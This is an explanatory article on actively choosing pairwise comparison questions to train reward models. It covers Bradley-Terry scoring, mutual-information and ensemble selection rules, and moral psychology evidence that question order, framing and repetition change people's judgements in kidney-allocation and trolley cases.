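# Active selection of comparison questions for reward models when human judgements drift or depend on question order

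## How comparisons train a reward model and how the next question is chosen

A reward model is a function, learned from people's choices between pairs of options, that gives any option a score. AI developers use the scores to train or steer a system. In each question, called a comparison query, a person sees two options and picks the better one. Answers take time and money to collect, and each one carries little information, as Bıyık notes in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022). Many methods therefore use the answers so far to choose the next query, looking for the pair whose answer should be most informative. This is called active selection, and its usual baseline is random selection. The standard methods assume that a person's preferences stay fixed during questioning and that earlier questions do not change later answers. Research on moral judgement gives reasons to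 doubt both assumptions.

In one comparison question, participants choose which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Either patient would gain 25 years of life from the transplant. Patient A could work 10 hours a week afterwards, has three elderly dependents and has waited five years. Patient B could work 30 hours a week, has no elderly dependents and has waited one year. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) reproduces this pair from an experiment in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), in which members of the public judged 60 such pairs in each of up to ten sessions.

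### From choices to scores

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, links a choice to a pair of scores. Write s(A) and s(B) for the scores of the two patients. The chance that the person picks A is then a logistic function of the difference:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[s(A) − s(B)]))

Two patients with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring patient's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Boerstler and colleagues model the score as a weighted sum of the patient's features and estimate separate weights for each participant. The prediction then depends only on the differences between the two patients' features. In the example, A minus B is −20 working hours, 0 years of life, +3 dependents and +4 years of waiting.

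Suppose a participant's weights are 0.05 per working hour, 0.4 per dependent and 0.1 per year of waiting. Patient A's lead is −1.0 + 1.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, so the predicted chance that the participant chooses A is 65%. Both patients would gain 25 years of life, so the weight on years of life doesn't affect this prediction, and the participant's answer can't show how much years of life matter to them.

In practice, the researcher has the answers and must estimate the weights. Maximum likelihood picks the weights that make the recorded answers most probable, which is equivalent to minimising the sum of −log P(answer) over all queries. Each answer pulls on the weights by (1 − p) times the feature difference between the chosen and the rejected patient, where p is the probability the model gave that answer, so more surprising answers pull harder. In the example, a choice of A pulls the weight on working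 hours down and the weights on dependents and waiting up, each by 0.35 times the difference in that feature. If the model had already given A a probability of 99%, the same choice would hardly have changed the weights.

With very few answers, the fitted weights can grow without limit. After a single choice of A, for example, the likelihood keeps rising as A's lead grows, so fitting procedures usually add a penalty on large weights. Neural network reward models are trained with the same loss, but the network's output replaces the weighted sum.

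A Bayesian learner keeps a whole distribution over possible weights where maximum likelihood keeps one estimate. After each answer it multiplies the old probability of every weight vector w by the probability which that vector gave to the answer, and rescales:

P(w | query, answer) ∝ P(answer | query, w) × P(w)

Suppose only two sets of weights are possible. The dependents-heavy weights above give A a 65% chance of being chosen. The work-heavy weights are 0.10 per working hour, 0.2 per dependent and 0.1 per year of waiting. They put A's score 1.0 below B's, which gives A a 27% chance. If both sets start out equally likely, a choice of A raises the probability of the dependents-heavy weights to 71%, and a choice of B lowers it to 33%. Real distributions cover a continuum of weights, so programs approximate them. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions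 from Human Preferences*, draw samples of weights, while Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, use a Gaussian approximation.

### Three rules for choosing the next query

A selection rule is a formula that scores candidate queries. For example, Keswani and colleagues draw 1,000 new pairs of patients at every step, score them all and ask about the pair with the best score.

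One family of rules uses the version space, the set of weight vectors that agree with every answer so far. A choice of A over B rules out all the weights that give B the higher score. The remaining weights lie on one side of a plane, a restriction that Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* course slides call a half-space constraint. The aim is to shrink the version space quickly, and a common shortcut is to ask about the pair nearest the current decision boundary. The program fits a linear classifier to the feature differences and answers collected so far, multiplies each candidate's feature difference by the fitted weights, and picks the candidate with the result closest to zero. The plane for that pair passes near the current estimate, so it should leave a sizeable part of the version space on each side, and either answer should remove a good deal.

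The pair closest to the boundary is not always the most informative. For example, Patient A might have one more dependent than Patient B, be able to work four more hours a week and have waited six years less. A's lead is 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.6 = 0 under the dependents-heavy weights and 0.2 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 0 under the work-heavy weights. The pair is exactly on the boundary for both candidate sets of weights and for any average of them. The rule therefore picks it ahead of the original kidney query, even though the answer would leave the odds between the two sets at 50:50.

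Mutual information between the answer and the weights avoids this trap. Houlsby and colleagues started from a natural goal, which is to ask the question that most reduces the expected entropy (a measure of uncertainty, in bits) of the distribution over weights. Computing that directly requires a separate Bayesian update for every candidate query and every possible answer. They showed that the same quantity has a form that involves only the entropy H of the answer:

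information = H(answer | data so far) − average over w of H(answer | w)

The first term is high when the learner cannot predict the answer, and the second is low when each weight vector predicts it confidently. A good query meets both conditions because plausible weight vectors confidently predict different answers. The method is called Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD) because it looks for this conflict.

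For the original kidney query, the two candidates give A probabilities of 65% and 27%. Their average is 46%, which has an entropy of 0.995 bits. The entropies under the separate candidates are 0.938 and 0.840 bits, which average 0.889. The query's expected information is the difference, 0.106 bits. For the pair on the boundary, the entropy of the average and the average entropy are both exactly 1 bit, so the expected information is zero. The maximum is 1 bit, which a query would yield if one candidate gave A a probability of 100% and the other gave it 0%.

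Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, read the second term as the person's own uncertainty, so the rule balances how much the learner has to learn against how easily the person can answer. They contrast it with volume removal, which picks the query whose answer is expected to eliminate the largest share of the weight distribution. They proved that volume removal gives its highest possible score to a query with two identical options, which in the kidney setting would mean showing the participant the same patient twice. Mutual information gives such a query a score of zero, the lowest possible.

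The remaining rule suits large neural networks because it needs no explicit distribution over weights. A developer trains several reward models on different resamples of the same answers, has each predict the winner of every candidate pair, and asks about the pair on which the predictions split most evenly. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) gives the usual score as p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of models that predict that A wins. With three models, a two-to-one split scores 2/9 and a unanimous prediction scores 0.

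Counting votes ignores how confident each model is. If every model in the ensemble gives A close to a 50% chance of being preferred, trivial differences between them can split the vote, and the pair then looks as valuable as one on which the models strongly disagree. Houlsby and colleagues make this criticism of query by committee, a voting method from 1992, which did poorly on an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points at the decision boundary. The criticism depends on the difference between epistemic uncertainty, which is the learner's ignorance of the weights, and aleatoric uncertainty, which is the randomness in the answers themselves. More answers can reduce only the first. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warn that one popular variant, the average entropy of the ensemble's predictions, measures aleatoric uncertainty.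 Choosing questions this way favours the pairs that people find hardest to answer.

The expression p(1 − p) has another use that is easy to confuse with the vote count. In the Stanford slides, p is the probability that the person chooses A, and p(1 − p) is a factor in the Fisher information, which measures how precisely one answer determines the weights. This factor peaks at 0.25 when both choices are equally likely and falls to 0.09 when p is 90%. The full formula also multiplies by the feature differences, so comparing two identical patients provides no information. A close choice is informative only if the patients differ in ways the learner is unsure about.

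All of these rules greedily pick the best next query without planning later ones, because finding the best sequence is computationally intractable. Bıyık and colleagues show that, for mutual information, the loss from choosing greedily is bounded, assuming the model of the person's answers is correct.

### Origins in robotics and deep reinforcement learning

In 2017, Sadigh and colleagues used volume removal to construct pairs of robot trajectories for people to compare. This was one of two lines of work from that year that gave active preference learning for reward models much of its present form. Biyik and colleagues report that the method was extremely slow because it searched a continuous space of states and actions for each question.

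In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots using people's choices between video clips one to two seconds long. They generated ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as they showed people, then showed the pairs with the highest variance in predictions across an ensemble of three reward models. They called this a crude approximation and reported that it did worse than random selection on some tasks. Kaufmann and colleagues find that uncertainty-based rules generally beat random selection in published comparisons, but still regard the choice of rule for a given task as an open question.

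Researchers still use the ensemble method from those older experiments. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) lists recent work that uses disagreement among reward models to select comparisons for annotation, including some that selects them from fixed pools of responses.

### Single queries, batches and pooled answers

In its purest form, active selection is sequential. The program updates the weights after each answer and then computes the next query. This uses every answer as soon as it arrives, but the person has to wait while the program works, and two people cannot answer in parallel.

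Batch selection chooses several queries at once and updates only after all the answers are in. Simply taking the highest-scoring queries works poorly because they tend to be near-copies of one another. Ten versions of the original kidney query, each with Patient B working an hour more or less, would be mostly redundant. Biyik and colleagues therefore choose batches that are diverse as well as informative, using a probability distribution that favours sets of dissimilar queries. A larger batch saves computing time but requires more queries overall, because later questions in the batch cannot build on the answers to earlier ones. For the same reason, an odd answer early in a batch does not affect which questions fill the rest of it.

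Boerstler and colleagues fit one set of weights per person, whereas Christiano and colleagues pooled the answers of several contractors in one reward model. Christiano and colleagues list inconsistency between contractors as a possible reason why human answers sometimes worked less well than simulated ones. A pooled model has only one score per option, so it represents disagreement between people as indecision in a single person. For one contested kidney pair in Boerstler and colleagues' experiment, 63% of answers favoured one patient and 37% the other. A pooled Bradley-Terry model would represent this as a weak shared preference, with a score difference of about 0.54, even if most individuals held firm and opposite views.

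Some pooled models give each person a reliability coefficient that scales the score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that this still assumes people have the same preferences and differ only in how consistently they express them. In other work, the scores themselves vary between people.

### What the update assumes

Both maximum likelihood and the Bayesian update rest on a product:

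P(all answers | w) = P(answer 1 | query 1, w) × P(answer 2 | query 2, w) × …

The formula assumes fixed weights, because the same w appears in every factor. It also assumes that answers are independent given the weights, because no factor includes an earlier query or answer. The formula is only useful if the model class is correct, meaning that some w in the model reproduces the person's actual choice probabilities. Keswani and colleagues list much the same assumptions for active selection and add that random error in the answers must be limited.

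Because multiplication gives the same result in any order, a model of this kind reaches the same conclusions when the same answers are entered in a different order. It therefore cannot represent an effect of question order. Any such effect changes the estimated weights or appears as random error.

If the assumptions hold, the update remains valid even when questions are chosen based on past answers. The choice of question 2 may depend on answer 1, but answer 1 is already part of the data. Given that answer, the choice does not depend on the unknown weights, so it cancels out of the calculation. If the assumptions fail, later questions may be based on answers the person would no longer give.

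A fitted model can be misspecified, meaning that it does not match the process that produced the answers, even when a participant's judgements never change. A participant may follow an if-then rule, such as favouring anyone who has waited more than four years and ignoring the exact number. They may count dependents more heavily when the patient is young, so that one feature changes the weight of another. Or they may react to something the model leaves out. A weighted sum of the listed features fits none of these people exactly, however many questions they answer.

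### Kinds of instability

Several processes can make a person answer the same query differently on two occasions, and they invalidate different parts of the product formula. The examples below are invented.

| Term | What varies | In the kidney setting |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | The preferences behind the answers change over time, whatever the questions were | A participant cares most about dependents in the first week and about waiting time in the second |
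| Order dependence | Earlier queries or answers affect later ones | After ten pairs that turn on dependents the participant picks Patient A; after ten that turn on working hours, Patient B |
| Framing effect | Wording or presentation changes the answer while the facts stay the same | The participant picks A when the question is who should receive the kidney, and picks A again when it is who should go without |
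| Response noise | A random error enters after the person has weighed the options | The patients seem nearly equal, and the participant picks B today and A tomorrow |
| Preference noise | The weights vary at random from one question to the next, with no trend | Dependents happen to count for more on this query than on the one before |

Drift violates the assumption that the weights are fixed, while order dependence means that answers are not independent. The two can occur together, because answering questions may itself change what a person cares about. Kaufmann and colleagues take this possibility seriously because psychological research suggests that people often construct their preferences as they are asked about them. The weights then change, but a different sequence of questions would have changed them differently, so the effect counts as order dependence.

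Keswani and colleagues model response noise by adding a random error ε to the difference between the two options' scores, so the person picks A whenever s(A) − s(B) + ε is above zero. An error of a given size can reverse the choice when the difference is small but not when it is large. The Bradley-Terry model already includes this kind of noise, with a particular bell-shaped distribution for ε, so moderate response noise at worst mildly violates the model's assumptions.

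For preference noise, they draw new weights for each query from a normal distribution around a fixed centre, then compute the scores. The random part of A's lead therefore grows with the distance between the patients' features, which does not happen in the standard model. Under response noise, the original kidney query and the pair on the boundary have errors of the same typical size. Under preference noise, with features in the units used here and equal noise on every weight, the typical error is 2.8 times as large on the original query as on the boundary pair, mainly because the patients in the original query differ by 20 working hours.

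Neither model accounts for slips, such as clicking the wrong button, which happen on easy questions too. Christiano and colleagues allowed for them by assuming that one answer in ten is random. This keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%, which limits how far a single unexpected answer can shift the reward model.

Boerstler and colleagues define response stability as the share of repetitions of a query on which a person gives their more frequent answer. Response instability is the remainder, so someone who picks A eight times out of ten is 80% stable and 20% unstable. With two options, instability cannot exceed 50%. In their experiments, it averaged roughly 10 to 18% on contested pairs. This figure combines the effects of every process in the table, so it cannot be used to tell which of them contributed to the instability.

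Query order is also distinct from the position of the options within a query. Someone who clicks on the left-hand patient whenever the choice feels close has a position bias, regardless of earlier queries. Boerstler and colleagues randomly swapped the two patients between left and right when they repeated a pair, shuffled the order of the features, and identified patients by their features rather than their side of the screen. In that design, a habit of clicking left raises measured instability, because the same patient appears on different sides, but it does not systematically favour either patient. The Bradley-Terry model has no term for position either, so it assumes that the chance of choosing A is the same on the left as on the right, although an analyst can estimate an added constant for the left-hand side.

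Order effects are harder to remove. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute them to growing familiarity with the task, preferences that change during the task, anchoring on earlier examples, and fatigue or boredom. Swapping the patients' sides affects none of these. An experimenter has to give the same queries to different people in different sequences to detect order effects. This is simple with random selection but harder with active selection, because each person's sequence then depends on their own answers.

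## Experiments on question order and framing in moral judgement

Since at least the 1990s, moral psychologists have shown people the same cases in different orders, mostly trolley problems. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading towards five people, and someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people accept diverting the trolley but reject pushing the man, although both acts save five people and kill one. Philosophers often defend this difference with the doctrine of double effect, which permits a death as a foreseen side effect of a greater good but forbids it as the means.

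### Ratings of the same case in different positions

Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, gave people three series of dilemmas, each in one of two opposite orders. Order changed the pattern of responses in the series that used a single kind of dilemma, but had no major effect in the two series that mixed kinds. They concluded that such effects were not always large and did not always appear.

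*Order Effects in Moral Judgments* (Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel, 2012) later reanalysed these results one case at a time and found effects in the mixed series too. In one of these series, the switch case came either first or after two medical dilemmas in which saving five dying patients means a healthy person dies. On a scale from −5 to +5, mean agreement with diverting the trolley was 2.9 when the case came first and 1.5 when it came last, a gap of about 0.55 standard deviations. Ratings of the two medical dilemmas hardly changed. The researchers chose these comparisons after the data were collected, so the reanalysis was more exploratory than confirmatory.

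Lombrozo (2009), in *The Role of Moral Commitments in Moral Judgment*, ran an experiment with 336 people, most of them Berkeley undergraduates. One third rated the switch case alone, one third rated the footbridge case alone, and the remaining 112 read both cases and then rated each. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not permissible) to 6 (definitely permissible). In the group that read both, the switch case averaged 4.59 when it came first and 3.80 when it came after the footbridge case, a gap of 0.63 standard deviations. Everyone in this group had read both cases before rating either, so the gap can't have arisen simply because half of them didn't yet know about the footbridge case.

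Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether training in philosophy protects people from order effects. Professional philosophers and two comparison groups judged cases about double effect, harmful acts versus harmful omissions, and moral luck, such as drunk driving that does or doesn't happen to kill someone. All groups showed order effects of similar size.

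Three years later, Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each person rated the switch case and either the footbridge case or a version of it in which a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor. The scale ran from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). The switch case averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a gap of 0.62 standard deviations, which is almost exactly the size of Lombrozo's.

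Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to think about arguments on both sides and about other versions of the case. Their response times roughly doubled, but the order effect did not shrink. It was also no smaller among philosophers who already knew the trolley problem, claimed expertise on it, or said they had held a stable opinion about it beforehand. These subgroup comparisons had less statistical power than the main ones, though the trends were towards larger effects among the experts. If annotators are similar, asking them how settled their views are would be a poor way to find those whose answers don't depend on order.

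*Putting the Trolley in Order* (Liao, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2011) studied the loop case, in which the side track curves back towards the five people, so diverting the trolley saves them only because it hits the one person and stops. Judith Jarvis Thomson had used this case to question the doctrine of double effect. According to *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?* (Andow, 2017), more people accepted diverting the trolley in the loop case after judging the switch case than after judging a case in which a button moves a bystander into the trolley's path. Comparing these two groups can't show which of the earlier cases changed the judgement, or whether both did.

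### Why one case moves the other more

Question order affects approval in the switch case more than in the footbridge case. In an experiment by Lanteri and colleagues, which Wiegmann and colleagues review, 94% of people found diverting the trolley acceptable when they judged it first, and 78% did when they judged it after the footbridge case. Acceptance of the push in the footbridge case was 46% in one order and 48% in the other.

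Wiegmann and colleagues then tested the asymmetry with 50 participants at the University of Göttingen. They built a chain of five cases, from pushing a person off a bridge (Push) to the ordinary switch case (Standard), with three variants in between so that neighbouring cases differed little. All five acts saved three railway workers and killed one stranger. Half the participants saw the cases in order from Push to Standard and half in reverse, rating each act before seeing the next. A separate group of 100 students had each rated a single case. The figures below are mean answers to whether the act should go ahead, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (absolutely).

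| Case | Rated alone | Chain starting with Standard | Chain starting with Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 1.95 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| Trap | 3.40 | 3.24 | 2.12 |
| Redirect | 4.15 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Run Over | 4.40 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Standard | 4.45 | 4.08 | 2.68 |

Starting with Push lowered the mean rating for Standard by 1.40 points, or about 0.95 standard deviations, and reversed the majority. When Push came first, 68% of participants disagreed with diverting the train in Standard, compared with 32% when Standard came first. Samples this small are noisy. Mean ratings differed by 0.37 between the students who rated Standard alone and the participants who rated it at the start of a chain, though neither group had seen another case beforehand. The order effect is nearly four times as large as that difference.

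Individual answers show how the gap arose. Of the 20 people who began by rejecting Push, only three came to accept a later act and ended up approving of Standard. Of the 17 who began by accepting Standard, 11 had switched to disapproving by the time they reached Push.

The two identical means of 2.16 are weak evidence that the footbridge judgement is unaffected by order. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's much larger sample, people rated the push as slightly less bad after the switch case (mean 5.2) than when it came first (mean 5.5). The difference is 0.18 standard deviations, less than a third of the effect that the push had on judgements of the switch case. An experiment with 25 people in each order would detect a difference of 0.18 only about one time in ten.

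Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms for this carry-over. The simplest is a wish for consistency. Someone who has just refused to kill one person to save five needs a reason to allow it in the next case. On its own, though, this wish would make each case influence the other equally. The asymmetry arises only if people hold one judgement more firmly, so that the weaker one changes. Wiegmann and colleagues raise a similar objection to Petrinovich and O'Neill's idea that the strength of the first response sets the strength of later ones.

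Wiegmann and colleagues suggest that people feel more need to justify a prohibition than a permission. A person who rejects the push may justify this with a principle, such as not killing an innocent person, and then apply it to other cases where it forbids the act. A person who starts by accepting the switch has no comparable principle in mind. Lanteri and colleagues favoured an emotional explanation, in which pushing someone triggers a strong reaction that affects later reasoning, while the calmer judgement about the switch does not. Wiegmann and colleagues note that both explanations could hold together, and that they can't distinguish between them with their data.

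*Sacrificing objects instead of persons* casts doubt on emotion as the whole explanation, because it reports what its subtitle calls "order effects without emotional engagement". Some of these effects were symmetric. The paper does not explain the symmetric effects, and a theory built only to produce the asymmetry would not explain them either.

Selective attention may also explain the order effect. The footbridge case makes the victim conspicuous, and someone who then reads the switch case may pay more attention to the person on the side track. That person's death would then weigh more in the judgement, even though the facts of the switch case are the same in either order.

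People may also change their judgements because they learn something from an earlier case. Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, distinguish updating effects, which appear when an experimenter records a judgement after each case, from genuine ordering effects, which appear in judgements recorded after people have seen all the cases. They argue that an updating effect alone is no reason to call a judgement unreliable, because it may be reasonable to change one's mind about the second case after considering the first. Most of the trolley experiments record a judgement after each case. Lombrozo's participants read both cases before rating either, so her result is harder to explain as learning from new information.

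Horne and Livengood also describe an experiment by Horne and colleagues in which people rated their agreement with a moral belief, judged a series of dilemmas and then rated the belief again. One dilemma, about killing a healthy person for transplant organs, was meant to challenge the belief. The researchers added other dilemmas and beliefs as distractors and labelled only the ends of the rating scale, to make it hard for participants to remember their first rating and deliberately adjust it. Horne and Livengood think these precautions support the view that the belief itself had changed.

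If an earlier question changes people's answers to a later one, a model that assumes independent answers is wrong, whether or not the change was reasonable. But the reason for the change affects which answers a developer should want. If people learned something from the first case, their later answers are a better guide to their views than their earlier ones. If the first case merely captured their attention, there is no reason to prefer the answers from either order.

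Similarity between cases seems to strengthen carry-over. Wiegmann and colleagues chose small steps between neighbouring cases for this reason, and found a gap of 1.40 points. Lombrozo found a gap of 0.79, also on a six-point scale, but had people go straight from one case to the other. The participants and wording differed too, and Wiegmann and colleagues call for an experiment that varies similarity directly. Petrinovich and O'Neill found that order mattered most in the series with a single kind of dilemma, which fits the same explanation. Queries for a reward model are often very similar. Every kidney query, for example, uses the same question and the same few features.

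### Framing with the facts unchanged

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also gave their participants a version of the "Asian disease" problem, which Tversky and Kahneman introduced in 1981. In this problem, a disease will kill 800 people unless the government acts. Under Program A, 200 people will be saved. Under Program B, there is a one in four chance that all 800 will be saved and a three in four chance that nobody will. Other participants read the same outcomes as numbers of deaths, so under Program A, 600 people will die. A parallel story about a nuclear meltdown used different numbers.

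Each program saves 200 people on average, but the wording strongly affected which one people chose. In the first problem they saw, 79% of philosophers picked the risky program when the outcomes were described as deaths, and 32% when they were described as people saved. Among non-philosophers, the figures were 83% and 43%. Instructions to consider different ways of describing the case made no detectable difference. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 1998 meta-analysis by Kühberger that found no significant relation between the type of participant and the size of framing effects.

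Each participant then saw the other story with the opposite wording. Answers to this second problem were closer to an even split, so the order effect partly offset the framing effect. Order and framing can therefore both affect the same answer, and an experiment that varies only one of them may misjudge both.

Some apparent framing effects may come from differences in how people interpret the wording. The psychologist David Mandel has argued that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make it sensible to prefer the safe program under that wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have influenced answers to the second problem as much as the first, and that experts should have shown smaller effects because they know the numbers are meant to be exact, but neither was the case.

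The wording of a question can also affect moral judgements. In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010) had people judge 15 short moral stories using one of four adjectives. People were more willing to call an act wrong or inappropriate than forbidden or blameworthy. These words aren't synonyms, so the result arises partly because the questions differed in meaning. If a reward-modelling project uses one wording throughout, this kind of effect stays constant across queries. It becomes a problem when a developer pools answers from projects that asked which option was "better", "safer" or "more appropriate".

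### How many answers survive

Defenders of moral intuition reply that most judgements stay the same when the order or wording changes. The figures mostly support this for order. In Lanteri and colleagues' experiment, order shifted acceptance of the switch by 16 percentage points and acceptance of the push by two. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, 24% of people gave the footbridge and switch cases the same rating when the switch came first and 45% when it came second, a shift of 21 points. The largest order effect here, for Run Over in the Göttingen chain, is 40 points. Switching between the "saved" and "die" wordings moved philosophers' answers by 47 points, so the defenders' claim only just holds for that problem.

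These shifts set a lower limit on the share of people whose answers depend on order, because an experiment that compares two groups measures only the net change. If 25% of people would become stricter after the footbridge case and 5% would become more lenient, the groups would differ by 20 points, even though order changes the verdict of 30%. Measuring the true share requires asking the same people in both orders, but then their second answers are also affected by memory of the first and by the ordinary inconsistency that test-retest studies measure.

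Critics of the reply add that withstanding one manipulation is not a demanding test. Someone unmoved by order may still be moved by wording, so the share of people whose answers withstand every such influence could be much smaller than the share who withstand any one. Horne and Livengood, by contrast, argue that a principle condemning every order-sensitive judgement would also condemn perception, memory and testimony, which are sensitive to order too. Both points make the size and frequency of the effects the main issue, and the evidence on these comes mainly from a handful of unusual cases.

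Another defence is that people's judgements about reasons may be stable even when their verdicts are not. People might give inconsistent answers about whether to divert the trolley but consistently judge that the victim's death counts against it. Andow tested this by changing who acts, because earlier work had found that people judge their own hypothetical actions more harshly than a stranger's. In his first experiment, 199 people read a trolley case about either "Abigail" or "you", then rated whether the death counted against the act and whether saving five people counted in its favour. Changing the actor had no detectable effect on these ratings, and a second experiment with 204 people gave the same result.

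Other features of the case did change people's reasons. When the story was about Abigail, 90% agreed that saving five people counted in favour of diverting the trolley, but only 69% agreed that it counted in favour of moving a bystander into its path. In the second experiment, each person judged two cases. On whether saving five counted in favour of the act, 20% agreed in one case and disagreed in the other, and 17% did so on whether the death counted against it. Dabbagh, in *Intuitions about moral relevance*, calls Andow's findings less than fully satisfying for intuitionists, even though the framing had no effect. A reward model that scores options with a weighted sum would also have trouble fitting these findings, because it gives each life saved the same weight in every case and many of these participants did not.

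For training a reward model, whether errors point the same way matters more than how many answers stay the same when question order or framing changes. Random errors largely cancel out over many answers. But if everyone sees the footbridge case first, their later answers all tend to shift towards disapproval, and adding more people makes the biased estimate more precise without correcting it. Randomising the order separately for each person removes this shared shift from pooled data, but not the order effect from a model of one person, who has seen only one order.

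### From ratings to forced choices

In a comparison query, a person chooses between two options shown together, while most of the experiments above collected separate ratings. Switching formats can reverse a moral ranking. *Moral preference reversals* reports six studies with a total of 719 participants. When people evaluated acts separately, they rated directly killing one person to save many others as worse than indirectly killing one person to save a few. When they evaluated the two together, they judged the direct killing that saved many to be better. They also favoured the direct killing more often in a matching task, where a person typically adjusts a number until two options seem equal, than in a straight choice.

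Lombrozo found a milder change in the same direction. Participants rated the switch case 2.03 points higher than the footbridge case when separate groups rated them, and 1.57 points higher when the same people read both. The gap narrowed because of participants whose answers to other questions showed that they put more weight on consequences. Seeing the cases side by side may plausibly make it easier to notice that the numbers of deaths are the same. Ratings of single cases are therefore an unreliable guide to what people would choose in a comparison, even without order effects.

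Comparisons protect against carry-over that shifts all of a person's scores equally. In the Bradley-Terry model, only the difference between the two scores affects the choice, so if an earlier question makes a person stricter about everything, both scores fall by the same amount and the predicted choice stays the same. Comparisons also protect against a person using up the top of the rating scale too early. Some of the order effects in the trolley experiments may be of these kinds, which would not change comparisons.

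Question order also changed the gap between cases. In the Göttingen experiment, participants who started with Standard rated it 1.92 points above Push, while those who started with Push rated Standard only 0.52 points higher. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's figures can be roughly translated into choices if we assume that people who rated the switch and footbridge cases equally would choose between them at random, and that the rest would pick the one they rated better. Leaving out the few who rated the switch as worse, 88% would choose the switch when it came first and about 78% when it came second. The score difference in a fitted Bradley-Terry model would fall from about 2.0 to 1.2, so the preferred act would stay the same but the fitted preference would be much weaker.

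When the options are closer together, the winner can change too. In the kidney example from the previous section, the dependents-heavy weights gave Patient A a 65% chance of being chosen. If a run of questions about employment temporarily doubled the weight on working hours, Patient A's lead would become −2.0 + 1.2 + 0.4 = −0.4, and the chance of being chosen would drop to 40%. A general increase in strictness would leave it at 65%. Of the proposed mechanisms, selective attention and newly adopted principles should worry a developer most, because they change how much particular features count.

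These experiments differ from reward modelling most in the length of the sequence. Most involve two to five cases, whereas annotators may answer dozens of queries in a sitting. In the Göttingen chain, carry-over showed no sign of fading. Compared with the opposite order, starting with Push lowered ratings by 1.12 points in the second case, 1.32 in the third and fourth, and 1.40 in the fifth. The first case might have had a lasting influence, or each answer might have influenced the next.

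Effects on general principles look less durable. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2012 experiment, 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after seeing the switch-type case first, and 46% did after seeing the footbridge-type case first. The corresponding figures in 2015 were 59% and 62%, a difference well within chance. In the 2015 experiment, the disease and nuclear problems came between the trolley cases and the question about the doctrine. Schwitzgebel and Cushman mention this as one possible reason for the change, along with the instructions to reflect and the absence of other types of case. If intervening questions do weaken the effect, mixing topics within a session would help, but the two questionnaires differed in several ways, so comparing them can't show that the intervening questions were responsible.

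Records from crowdsourced labelling could show how carry-over behaves over longer runs, provided the platform drew the queries in random order. An analyst would check whether a pair where the main difference was dependents raises the weight people give to dependents in the next pair, then two pairs later, and so on until the effect disappears. Because the order was random, the content of the previous query is not systematically related to the worker's own preferences. The previous answer would make a poorer test, because a worker who cares about dependents will tend to favour them in both queries even if the first had no influence on the second.

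## How often people change their answers when asked again

Someone may answer the same comparison query differently on another day because of carry-over from earlier questions, because they have changed their mind, or because the options seem so close that the choice is almost random. In test-retest studies, researchers ask the same person the same question more than once to measure the combined effect of these causes. In studies of moral comparisons, people depart from their usual answer about 1% of the time on easy pairs and up to about 20% on hard ones.

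### Kidney pairs repeated over two weeks

Boerstler and colleagues spread their ten sessions of comparing pairs of kidney patients over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, once in the first study and twice in the second, so a participant who completed the second study judged each of them 20 times. Three of the six had an obvious choice, and the researchers designed the other three to divide opinion. In one of those three, Patient A had an elderly dependent and had waited two years longer, while Patient B would gain ten more years of life and could work twice as many hours.

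Participants gave their usual answer about 99% of the time on the obvious pairs. They did so 90% of the time on the one pair that really divided participants in the first study, and 86 to 88% of the time on the three contested pairs in the second. The paper's abstract gives instability on contested pairs as 10 to 18%, but the averages for these four pairs range from 10 to 14%. These averages come from small groups, 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second, because the researchers excluded anyone who answered fewer than half of the queries.

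People varied widely in how often they changed their answers. Only five of the 52 never changed an answer on any of the six pairs. On each contested pair, between 15 and 23 people always gave the same answer, while three or four split their answers almost evenly.

A group can split almost evenly even when its members answer consistently. For the pair described above, 53% of all answers favoured Patient A, but participants gave their own usual answer 86% of the time on average. If everyone had tossed a coin, that average would have been about 59%, because one side usually comes out slightly ahead over 20 tosses. Most of the disagreement was therefore between people who held different views.

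Stability scores are hard to compare across studies. Chance inflates them more when there are fewer repetitions, so someone who answered by tossing a coin and saw a pair only six times would score 66% on average. A study that asks only twice measures how often the two answers differ, which happens more often than a person departs from their usual answer. If someone departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, any two of their answers will differ 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. Applying this formula to the averages and spreads for the contested pairs in the second study implies that two answers from the same person would differ about one time in five.

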